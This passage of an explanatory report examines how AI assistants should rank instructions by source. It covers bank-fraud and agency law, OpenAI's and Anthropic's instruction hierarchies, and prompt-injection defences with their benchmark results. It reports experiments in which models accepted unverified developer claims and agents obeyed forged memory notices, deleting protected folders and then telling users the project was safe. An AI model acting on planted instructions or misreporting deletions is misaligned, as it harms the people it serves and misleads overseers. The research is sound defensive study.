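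The American equivalent, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), is a more modest template for state legislation. The West Virginia Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature*, which enacts section 9 of the Act, attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. This may be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure was effective. A successful check is therefore evidence of who sent the message, which the supposed sender can dispute with other evidence. The Arizona Legislature's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* also covers the acts of a person's "electronic agent", which would seem to include an assistant that places orders.

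### Payment orders and security procedures

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another template for American states, covers bank transfers, mainly those by businesses. Under section 4A-202, published by the Arizona Legislature as *Authorized and verified payment orders*, a payment order is effective as the customer's if the customer authorised it or is bound by it under the law of agency. If the bank and customer have agreed on a *security procedure* for checking that orders are authentic, an order the bank has verified that way is also effective as the customer's, "whether or not authorized". The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure and accepted the order in good faith.

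Under section 4A-203, the loss returns to the bank if the customer can prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone the customer entrusted with payment orders or the procedure. The customer must prove the same about anyone who got into its transmitting equipment, or who obtained the information needed to defeat the procedure from a source it controlled. It does not matter whether the customer was careless. The customer bears the loss if a thief copied the access codes from the customer's computer, but the bank bears it if the thief stole them from the bank.

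### One forged order for 40,000 dollars

Suppose an outsider forges the name of the bookkeeper's firm on a $40,000 order. The order goes either to a supplier, for laptops to be delivered to a rented garage, or to the firm's bank, for a transfer to the forger's account. The example needs both versions because the American rules for electronic records generally and the rules for payment orders cover different transactions. The table shows who bears the loss if the forger has vanished. In the right-hand column, the firm had agreed to a checking procedure, the recipient followed it properly, and the forged order passed.

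| Rule | No agreed procedure | Forged order passes an agreed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law alone, either order | The recipient | The recipient, unless the firm's own conduct made the forger seem authorised |
| Model Law article 13, laptops | The supplier | The firm |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act section 9, laptops | The supplier | The supplier, if the evidence shows a forgery |
| Sections 4A-202 and 4A-203, transfer | The bank | The firm, unless it proves that the order didn't come through its own people, systems or information |
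| English banking law, transfer | The bank | The bank, unless its contract with the firm provides otherwise |

The forgery is the same in both columns, and the firm may have done nothing wrong in either. Under article 13 and the American payment rules, the firm bears the loss because it agreed in advance to be bound by any instruction that passed the check. A recipient who skips a step of the check loses that protection. English law, by contrast, leaves the loss with the bank by default. Lord Leggatt describes a bank's duty to follow its customer's instructions as strict, so the bank cannot debit the account for a payment the customer did not authorise unless the two have agreed otherwise.

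A recipient gains much less from a check it devised itself. If the supplier calls the telephone number printed on the forged order and the forger answers, the supplier has tried to verify the order, but the firm had not agreed to that procedure, so under article 13 the supplier bears the loss.

### The customer who was deceived

The claimant in *Philipp* gave her instructions in person. In 2018 a fraudster who claimed to be working with the National Crime Agency persuaded Mrs Philipp and her husband that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". One call appeared to come from the agency's number, and another from the mobile of a police officer who visited the couple to warn them about the fraud. Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch twice and ordered transfers of £400,000 and £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. Before each transfer, the bank phoned to ask whether she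 had made the request and wanted to go ahead, and she said yes. A third transfer failed only because the police had alerted the bank.

She argued that the bank should have held back her orders if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were an attempt to misappropriate her money. The duty came from *Quincecare*, a case in which a company's chairman had ordered payments to defraud the company. The judge, Steyn J, had treated the duty as a compromise between letting banks work efficiently and protecting customers from fraud. On that reasoning, the Court of Appeal thought it at least possible that a bank owed a similar duty to a deceived customer.

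The Supreme Court rejected it. Lord Leggatt thought that compromises of this kind are for legislators, and that a court interpreting a contract should ask what the parties agreed. He explained *Quincecare* as a case about authority. A bank has to check when it has reason to suspect that an agent is defrauding the customer, because the customer may not have authorised the agent's order. Mrs Philipp gave the order herself and meant to make the payments. Being deceived about the reason gave her a claim against the fraudster, but it did not make her intention any less real. Guildhall Chambers, whose barristers acted for her, noted in a 2023 summary that she could still take to trial a separate claim about the bank's steps to recover the money.

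The firm would likewise bear the loss of the 40,000 dollars if an authorised bookkeeper had sent it after a convincing call from someone posing as an auditor. This would be so under every rule in the table, with or without an agreed check. Authentication and authorisation would both have succeeded, but the payment would still have defeated the firm's purpose in having a bookkeeper.

In 2023, Parliament passed a statute requiring the payments regulator to set up a reimbursement scheme for some cases of this kind. The judgment describes plans to split the cost equally between the sending and receiving institutions. The planned scheme covered only consumers, charities and very small businesses, and only payments made through Faster Payments, a domestic system, so it would not have helped with transfers like Mrs Philipp's. The scheme is a policy choice about sharing losses and does not imply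 that the customer's order was invalid.

### Unlawful orders

Even a genuine order from the right person cannot oblige a bank to act unlawfully, but a bank that refuses may have to be right that the act would be unlawful. In a New Zealand case that Lord Leggatt cites, a bank refused a payment because it reasonably believed that the payment would assist a breach of trust. There was no evidence of wrongdoing, and the bank's reasonable belief was no defence when the customer sued. In the UK, however, a bank may refuse a transfer if it suspects money laundering. It commits an offence if it makes a transfer that it suspects would help someone use criminal property, unless it first obtains official authorisation.

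The best-known rule of this kind concerns soldiers. Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime on a superior's orders remains responsible unless three conditions all hold: they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not *manifestly* unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. A soldier who carries out a massacre therefore has no excuse, even if the order was authenticated and came from a real general. Under the "manifestly" standard, soldiers can follow most orders without a legal inquiry but must refuse plainly criminal ones.

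An Australian judge, McGarvie J, proposed a limit on a bank's duty to carry out orders that does not depend on crime. A carrier told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform should not leave them there if the platform is about to burn. Similarly, a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers, knowing what the bank knew, would not want it carried out. Lord Leggatt discussed the idea in *Philipp*, but it was not the basis for deciding the appeal.

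This limit looks attractive for an assistant that has read more of the firm's mail than the bookkeeper has. But an attacker could exploit it by planting false information, such as an email reporting that a regular supplier has changed its bank account. An assistant with this latitude would need to check the source of its facts about as carefully as the source of its instructions.

### Assistants that act on planted text

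A court would not hold the assistant to a bargain. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, says that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. UNCITRAL (2025), the guide to UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, likewise treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Article 7 of that law attributes a system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on, or otherwise to the person who uses the system to carry out those actions. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits. The person cannot escape attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

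Suppose instead that the firm's own assistant orders the laptops after reading an email in which somebody has hidden an instruction to do so. Article 7 attributes the order to the firm. Article 8, which countries may leave out when they enact the law, would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or ought to have known, that the firm did not expect it. The guide applies the article to outputs affected by "third-party interference", a phrase broad enough to cover prompt injection.

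The outcome depends mostly on the second condition. The firm can disown the order if the supplier planted the instruction to increase its sales, but it has to pay for the laptops if a stranger planted the instruction and the supplier honestly shipped them. The first condition may become harder to meet. British and American government bodies have published warnings about prompt injection, so a supplier could argue that a firm that connects an assistant to its mailbox should expect some attacks to succeed.

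After paying the supplier, the firm can still pursue any claim it may have against the company that provided the assistant, because the Model Law does not affect such claims. The Model Law applies only in countries that have enacted it. The secretariat's 2026 note suggests that the Model Law's attribution rule could also serve outside contracts, as a default for messages that automated systems generate.

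Now suppose the planted email makes the assistant transfer the 40,000 dollars from the firm's bank account, using credentials the firm gave it, and the order passes the bank's security procedure. To recover the money under section 4A-203, the firm would have to prove that the attacker had not worked through the firm's systems, but the attacker did so by using the firm's assistant to send the order.

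Under English law, the assistant could be compared to Lord Terrington, a signatory who used his power against his principal. A bank with grounds for suspicion would then have to check before paying. Alternatively, the firm could be compared to Mrs Philipp, who was deceived into giving a real order, and the bank would have to pay. Terrington seems the closer comparison, since nobody at the firm decided to make this payment. But Terrington was dishonest and was legally an agent, and the assistant is neither. None of the judgments discussed here involved a language model, so we can only predict how a court would treat a payment of this kind.

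Businesses can reduce that uncertainty by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 working draft of terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it. The institute adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025.

A contract can name a check and settle who pays when it fails, but a court that enforces the contract learns little about how well the check works. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp twice, and both calls correctly established that she wanted to pay. Under section 4A-202, whether a procedure is commercially reasonable depends partly on what similar banks and customers use, so a weak check could meet the standard if the whole industry relied on it. Court cases are also a poor sample, because nobody has a loss to sue over when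 a bank stops a forged order. A judge would see a single forged order that got through, whether the procedure stops 999 in 1,000 or only half.

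## Developers' rules and training experiments: teaching models to rank sources

A developer can test a model by sending it thousands of forged instructions and counting how many it follows, but must first decide how the model should respond. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for this, and researchers have tried several ways of training models to follow such rules.

### OpenAI's chain of command

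The *chain of command* in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more levels than the role tags do. Root rules are at the top. They come only from the Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies, and no message can override them. System-level rules, also from OpenAI, rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly waives the guideline against swearing.

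The model is supposed to gather every instruction in the Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the rank of whatever contains it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, has been replaced by a later message of the same rank, or seems to be a mistake. It should include instructions from a stranger's email only if someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the email.

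A developer can give quoted text authority over some parts of a reply and not others. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore anything in them that would affect substance. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of every reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The assistant should add the line and refuse the discount.

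Users can also delegate authority to a file implicitly. Programmers often leave guidance for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, and a user who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow that file without being told to. OpenAI wants the model to consider how much control the user probably has over a file. An AGENTS.md file in the project's own folder deserves more trust than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. This guidance is reasonable, but a file's location is good evidence of who wrote it only while attackers can't write there.

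Under the rule about containers, a user message attributed to OpenAI still has only a user's authority, and a web page attributed to OpenAI has none. OpenAI can give system-level instructions only through the Spec, its policies and system messages. In another example, a system message instructs the model to ignore all safety policies in a "safety testing mode", and OpenAI wants the model to refuse. The model doesn't need to find out who wrote the message, because nobody can lift a root rule through a system message.

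OpenAI's models don't always do this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives three reasons: the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, training can't cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Anthropic's principals

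Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The company's summary, *Claude’s new constitution*, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its API, and end users. Under Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Claude gives them decreasing trust in roughly that order, but the ranking is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some trust. This is a milder version of Adams's view that an egregious order counts against whoever gave it. Principals are classified by their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who writes a system prompt is acting as an operator.

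Claude should treat instructions in anything else it reads, including emails, search results and tool outputs, as information. OpenAI's rule is much the same, but Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons and less on a procedure for sorting instructions.

Under the constitution, Claude should assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. If another AI agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, which may be wrong. Claude is also supposed to judge a channel by who can write to it and whether Claude can inspect it, and never to assume that any channel is fully secure.

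These rules make it hard for Anthropic to tell Claude something true and have Claude believe it. Anthropic adds to the problem by testing Claude in artificial scenarios that it can't always disclose. The company writes that it hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it when it counts, and to establish trusted communication in both directions, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. A secret phrase would stop working as soon as it leaked into public text. A digital signature would last longer, but Claude would still depend on its host to report honestly whether the signature was valid.

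### Why a request for caution needs less proof

Anthropic also wants Claude to scrutinise requests to unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. The reason is the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a message is genuine, *b* the benefit of following it if it is, and *c* the cost of following it if it is forged. Following the message is better than ignoring it when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

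*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose someone claiming to be the firm's owner writes in the bookkeeper's chat, telling the assistant to ask before sending anything outside the firm. A needless question does little harm, say 1 unit, and a necessary one might prevent 9. The assistant should comply if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the owner wrote the message. Now suppose the person tells it to stop asking. Complying prevents 1 unit of harm if the owner wrote the message but might cause 99 if a thief did, so the assistant should comply only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the owner wrote it. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds will usually be far apart.

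A simpler reason to accept the first message is that the bookkeeper is entitled to ask for extra confirmations, so it doesn't matter whether the owner or the bookkeeper wrote it. This reasoning doesn't extend to a web page, whose author isn't entitled to ask the assistant for anything. Doing less can also be harmful. A forged instruction to stop paying suppliers or to keep quiet about a suspicious login may seem cautious, but following it could cost the firm more than a wrongly sent invoice.

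### Marking the text

The simplest way to make a model treat text according to its source is to change the model's input. *Spotlighting*, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2024, needs no training. The host marks all text from outside and states in the system prompt that marked text is data, never an instruction. The mark can be a delimiter at each end of the text, an unusual character between words, or an encoding of the whole text that the model must decode. A mark that runs through the text has an advantage over delimiters, because an attacker who guesses the closing delimiter can type it and make the text that follows appear unmarked.

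In their tests on OpenAI's GPT models, Hines and colleagues cut the attack success rate from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent. The encoded form works only with models that can decode text reliably. All three forms also depend on the model following the system prompt's explanation of the marks, and getting a model to stick to its system prompt was the original problem.

*StruQ* (2025), by Chen, Piet and colleagues, changes both the host and the model. The host puts the developer's prompt in one field and outside data in another, separates them with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that resembles those tokens. The researchers then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Some examples include an instruction in the data field, paired with a correct answer that responds only to the prompt field. This is a partial equivalent of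 the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection. The filter keeps the boundary where the host put it, but the model still processes both fields with the same network and has only learned to treat them differently.

### Training on pairs and on conflicts

StruQ trains a model to imitate good answers. *SecAlign*, a 2025 method from an overlapping group of researchers, also shows the model bad ones. Each training example contains an injected instruction and two answers, one that does the user's task and one that does the attacker's. SecAlign uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the model to minimise this quantity for each pair:

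loss = −log σ( *β* × *Δ* )

Here *Δ* is the increase in the good answer's log-probability from training, minus the increase in the bad answer's. The constant *β* sets the scale, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as training moves probability from the bad answer to the good one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) reports that SecAlign produced a log-probability margin between good and bad answers 2.8 times as large as imitation alone did.

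Separating prompt from data requires only two levels. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI extended the idea to a ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the starting point for most later work. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic examples with three levels of instruction. In examples where instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In examples without conflicts, they split a compound request such as "write a poem, in Spanish, in four lines" across several levels and trained the model to satisfy all of it. The examples without conflicts matter because a model trained only on conflicts could do well by ignoring everything below the top level.

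OpenAI followed this in 2026 with IH-Challenge, a training set for newer models. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that its tasks are kept easy. A model that fails one has probably ranked the conflicting instructions wrongly, since it could have followed either.

### Putting the source into the network

Reserved tokens mark where a passage starts and ends, so a model has to carry that information forward over every word in between. Another group of methods attaches the source to each token. A language model begins by turning each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. With *instructional segment embeddings*, which Wu and colleagues introduced, the network learns an additional list of numbers for each level of the hierarchy and adds it to every token from that level:

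final embedding = token embedding + level embedding

If a learned vector marking the source is added to each token's embedding, the word "forward" in a stranger's email enters the network as different numbers from the same word typed by the bookkeeper. ASIDE (Zverev et al., 2025) gets a similar effect without a learned vector by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount. The rotation preserves the relations among those tokens while moving them away from the instruction tokens.

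Kariyappa and Suh (2025) argued that a signal added only at the input can fade as the network's layers transform it, so they injected a learned signal for the source's level into every layer. They report that attacks that use the model's weights to search for effective text succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier methods.

An attacker who writes text can't produce any of these signals, because the host chooses the level. But the network can still learn to make little use of them, or to use them for something its designers didn't intend.

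### A five-level experiment

Bolliger and Jäger combined reserved tokens, segment embeddings and preference training in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their hierarchy has five levels, numbered from 0: the platform's policies, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and tool output. Any two levels can conflict, and they wrote tests for all ten pairs.

They also changed the DPO loss. The standard version treats every violation as equally serious, although a web page that overrides platform policy is worse than one that overrides a user's formatting request. Their version subtracts a margin from *β* × *Δ*, so training has to push the two answers further apart when the violation is worse. If the level that should win is *i* and the attacking level is *j*, the margin in the better of their two versions is:

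margin = 0.3 × (*j* − *i*) × (4 − *i*)

The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when tool output attacks platform policy, and 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it attacks the user's message. The other version leaves out the last factor, so the margin depends only on the distance between levels. Results in the table are percentages.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Same conflicts as plain text, without markers | Harmless prompts refused |
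|---|---|---|---|
| None, reserved tokens added | 24.5 | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| Imitation only | 33.2 | 49.3 | 9.2 |
| Standard DPO | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| DPO, margin from distance | 71.9 | 84.3 | 2.4 |
| DPO, margin from distance and rank | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |
| Margin from distance, no segment embeddings | 67.7 | 81.0 | 57.6 |
| Margin from distance, trained on three levels | 77.8 | 78.0 | 7.4 |

Markers hurt the performance of a model that has never trained on them. The first row's 24.5 per cent is low partly because the untrained model returned an empty answer about half the time. Preference training made by far the largest difference. The more elaborate margin scored only 2.4 points higher than standard DPO on conflicts, and Bolliger and Jäger trained each version once, so the difference could be chance. The halving of refusals is more convincing, though it comes from the same single runs.

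The best model resolved 97.5 per cent of conflicts between platform policy and tool output, but averaged 71.9 per cent on conflicts between neighbouring levels, where legitimate parties are most likely to disagree. For example, a firm's rules for its assistant may conflict with one employee's settings.

### Learning the wrong cue

In the table, the model without segment embeddings did only slightly worse on conflicts, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so it had learned something other than a ranking. Bolliger and Jäger think that it could detect the structure of a prompt but not which level each part came from, and so became more likely to refuse any structured prompt.

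Three-level training gave platform policies, the developer's prompt and individual users' settings the same rank, so it did not teach the model which of them should win. The model still resolved most conflicts over platform policy correctly, apparently because it recognised the style of a policy, which forgers can copy. It scored 51.1 per cent on conflicts between the developer's prompt and a user's settings, which look much alike.

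Models can also learn position as a false cue. In most training examples, the trusted instruction comes first and the data after it. A model that has learned to obey the system role and one that has learned to obey whatever is near the start will give the same answers on those examples, so their scores can't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues separated the two in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). They fine-tuned models to distinguish roles, then put harmless extra text ahead of the real instruction. Performance fell, although every role was still correctly marked. The models had relied partly on closeness to the start of the input and partly on the type of task in the text.

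Varying the order in training helps with that shortcut, but others may remain. Wang and colleagues preferred to strengthen the cue that separates the system's tokens from the user's. A model receives a position number for each token, and they left a gap in the numbering between the two groups, which made the boundary easier to detect wherever it fell.

This matters in long tasks, where the bookkeeper might type a correction after the assistant has read forty emails. A model that had learned to rank text by its position instead of its role could give the correction too little weight. An attacker who got text into the beginning of the input would also have more influence than the role tags indicate.

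### How well models keep to the ranking

Two benchmarks from 2026 use different methods to test how models rank sources. For *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) wrote 2,323 scenarios with a conflict and 365 without, and ran each one five times on each of 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the rest, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave. Some of these tool scenarios take place in simulated workplaces, where the model acts as a coding, retail or health-support agent and chooses its own tool calls, and those calls affect what happens next.

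On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6 per cent of conflicts with users and kept to the user's task in 69.6 per cent of conflicts with tool output. Without a conflict, they succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time in both settings, so the tasks weren't the obstacle. A model that did well in conflicts with users could still do much worse in conflicts with tool output. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7 per cent with users and 61.2 per cent with tool output.

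Models' resistance to planted text depended heavily on what it told them to do. They resisted 94.0 per cent of the time when it tried to get an agent to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9 per cent of the time when it told them to answer in another language. Models may therefore resist dangerous requests partly because they recognise the danger, and less because of the source. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly harmless instructions to separate the two effects, but concede that safety training may still affect some of the results. Forged warnings also worked fairly often, as models carried on with a required step that planted text told them to skip in only 63.9 per cent of cases.

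Adding a detailed warning about tool output to the system prompt raised average resistance from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent. The effect varied widely between models, so a firm can't assume that a warning which protects one model will protect another. Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both started at about 31 per cent, but with the warning Grok reached 88.9 per cent and Nova 35.2.

A model could score well by refusing to do anything, so McCauley and colleagues had another model check 10,000 of the successful answers in the tool setting. It rated 79 per cent as fully completing the user's task and nearly 17 per cent as substantially completing it.

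Zhang and colleagues tested whether models can follow finer rankings than role tags can express. In a group chat, for example, administrators, moderators and ordinary members may all write in the user role, and a coding agent may find several instruction files with different levels of authority. The benchmark gives each instruction a number and tells the model that the lower number takes priority when instructions conflict. A programming task might include instructions to indent with two spaces, four spaces and tabs, each with its own number. The 853 tasks have up to 12 priority levels, and the numbers are assigned at random, so models can't rely on an instruction's position or on how sensible it seems.

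The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent. To pass, a model has to satisfy every winning instruction, and on the programming tasks, which average six of them, its code also has to work. A model that had an independent 90 per cent chance of following each of six instructions would satisfy all six only 53 per cent of the time. This strict scoring explains only part of the low pass rate. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and raised the number of levels from 6 to 12, and every model they tested did worse, by 7 to 24 percentage points.

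Shifting the numbers in the labels by up to three also switched at least 8 per cent of outcomes between pass and fail in five of six models, even though the order of the numbers and the correct answer stayed the same. More reasoning improved results, with GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks rising from 15.5 per cent with no reasoning to 60.9 per cent at its high setting.

Four models appear in the main results of both benchmarks, though not necessarily with the same settings. The scores are in per cent.

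| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output | Up to 12 numbered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 32.7 |

Opus 4.6 followed none of the planted instructions and Grok 4.20 followed more than a third, yet their scores in the last column are within two points of each other. A model can ignore tool output by applying one rule everywhere, but comparing a dozen numbers takes reasoning, and training on role tags seems to help little with that. A firm that wants its assistant to rank an owner, a director, a bookkeeper and a temp probably can't rely on a high score on the usual tests.

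Developers' own reports mostly cover the simpler, two-level tests. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, gave scores above 99 per cent on such tests, including protecting the system prompt. All these models have successors, including GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection better in OpenAI's tests. It still advises firms to have their own software check every tool call against what the user is allowed to do, and to require a person's approval for payments.

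### When the attacker can try again

Opus 4.6 got its perfect score against a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), including Spotlighting and StruQ. They designed attacks for each defence, using automated searches that adjusted the text according to the model's responses, and recruited people to compete at breaking the defences. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most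 of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

The original figures may have been correct, but they measured only how well a defence handles attacks that existed before it was built. Training widens the gap between those figures and performance against later attacks, because a model trained on certain kinds of injection can learn to recognise them, just as Wang and colleagues' models learned position. Its score on similar attacks then rises whether or not it has learned anything about sources.

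Some of these searches needed access that an outsider wouldn't have, such as the model's weights or thousands of its responses. A stranger who emails the bookkeeper's firm may get one try and never see the result. But many firms use the same few models, so the stranger can often practise on the same one elsewhere. The adaptive figures seem the better guide for a bank transfer, though the fixed tests may be good enough for sorting newsletters.

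### Obeying a label and checking it

Even a model that resisted all of these attacks would still depend on correct labels. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted party assigns the privilege numbers, and they warn that an attacker could tag malicious text with a high privilege. A model with a perfect score on their benchmark would follow that tag. If the host mistakenly gives a stranger's email the owner's number, a better-trained model is more likely to obey the email.

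McCauley and colleagues illustrate the difference with a permission checker, a tool whose decisions the system prompt tells the assistant to follow. When the assistant enforces the checker's decisions, it is following the system prompt. A document that claims to contain one of those decisions does not have the system prompt's authority, even though it also arrives as tool output. The assistant can tell the two apart only if its host records which tool each came from.

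Some of the methods protect the label. StruQ's filter stops an attacker from typing a field boundary, and only the host chooses the level for a segment embedding. But neither helps with text that a user pastes into a message, because the host knows only that the user sent it. OpenAI asks its models to infer from the text itself where the pasted part begins, and to treat that part as if it were in quotation marks.

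## Behavioural experiments: whether models check who is asking

Tests of the instruction hierarchy give a model correct labels and record whether it obeys them. Often, though, the labels don't show whether a claim of identity or approval is true. Someone in the bookkeeper's chat may claim to work for the company that built the assistant, or the assistant may find a note in its memory saying that the owner has approved deleting last year's files. The assistant can't check either claim. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave models claims like these and recorded what the models concluded, said or did.

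### A test the model writes and marks itself

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 all declined to take the user's word for it. The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would tell one of its developers from an ordinary user. If a model wrote the questions, the researchers answered them and asked the model whether the user was a developer.

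Claude refused to write the test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote one, but added that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded that it couldn't verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about topics such as training data, in-house evaluation and the development team's structure, and both declared the user verified. Qwen welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Llama, in a longer conversation, also accepted the user as its developer. The researchers' answers combined public information about the models with detailed engineering explanations, and they supplied no credentials.

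A quiz can identify someone only if the examiner can check the answers against a record. A bank can check a customer's mother's maiden name against its files, but Mistral had no record of the name of the undisclosed dataset it asked about, so it could judge only whether the reply sounded like a developer's. The same model also chose the questions, decided what a good answer would contain and marked the results. Harder questions wouldn't help, because an impostor could use another model to answer them. A real developer might even do worse than an impostor, since few employees would reveal an undisclosed dataset to a chatbot.

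Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user's new status changed what they would disclose, which tools they would use or when they would refuse. Both answered no, but models can be wrong about how they would behave. Llama received actual requests for server names, internal addresses and keys, and still refused them. However, it started claiming to see its own settings and servers, and some of what it described didn't match the Windows computer it was running on.

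The study is very small. Abbas and Xu describe one trial for each model and report no repeats. Chat models' answers vary from run to run, so the three acceptances out of five could have been two or four if the test had been repeated. Abbas and Xu also did not submit a set of bad answers, so it is unclear whether Qwen and Mistral would have verified anyone who filled in the form. The results show that this failure can happen in current products, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

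A mistaken verdict about the user's identity does little damage if it stays in one chat. It is more serious if the host saves a summary calling the user a verified developer, because the model may treat that as established fact in a later session. Abbas and Xu warn that this could happen but didn't observe it.

### Forged notices in an agent's memory

Leong tested what agents do with false records already in their memory. In the main trials, the model is a file assistant with a tool for deleting files. Its memory contains a recorded instruction to preserve a project's files and a forged notice claiming the authority to have them deleted. The trials measure whether the model calls the tool, which is simulated, so no files are lost. In the version of the paper dated 20 October 2026, Leong withdraws the first version's interpretation of its main results, including the claim that models recognised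 forgeries while obeying them.

Given one fixed notice that named the project's folder, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the delete tool in all 150 trials. When Leong removed the forged authority but kept the instruction to delete, the rates fell to 0, 36 and 62 per cent respectively. GPT-4.1-mini therefore deleted only when the notice claimed authority, while Gemini deleted despite the preservation record in most trials even without that claim. None of the Anthropic models deleted anything in response to this notice.

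### One set of trials, three rates

Because a single notice may happen to suit some models, Leong wrote 50 notices that varied in tone, length and claimed source, and ran each one ten times on each of 29 models, which produced 14,294 valid trials. Under the scoring rule fixed beforehand, a trial counted only if the model's delete call named the protected folder.

None of the 50 notices named a folder, so the models had to choose one. Most chose the folder that contained the protected one. On a real computer, deleting the outer folder would normally delete everything inside it, but under the rule those trials counted as refusals. Leong therefore reports the same trials under three rules.

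| What counts as carrying out the notice | Trials that count | Average over the 29 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 164 | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A delete call that would cover the protected folder | 1,823 | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any delete call | 2,851 | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

The averages give every model equal weight, so they differ slightly from the counts divided by 14,294.

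The middle figure seems the most useful, because the files' owner would want to know whether they still existed. But Leong chose the rule behind it after seeing the data, and 1.7 of the 12.9 points depend on treating a call that named no folder as a call on the whole workspace. The simulated tool also reported success for every call, so nobody knows exactly what a real system would have deleted. The lowest figure has the advantage of a rule chosen in advance, but that rule measures how models name folders as well as whether they accept forged notices.

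Two other models read what the agents wrote in the trials that only the middle rule added. In 94 per cent of these trials, the agent reported deleting the workspace, an outer folder or all the files. In 62 per cent, it reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected project was safe. A bookkeeper who relied on the assistant's report would often not have learned of the loss until they opened the folder.

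None of the three averages describes AI agents in general, because Leong picked the 29 models for their availability and the results varied widely between models. Under the middle rule, eight models never carried out a notice and thirteen did so more than 5 per cent of the time.

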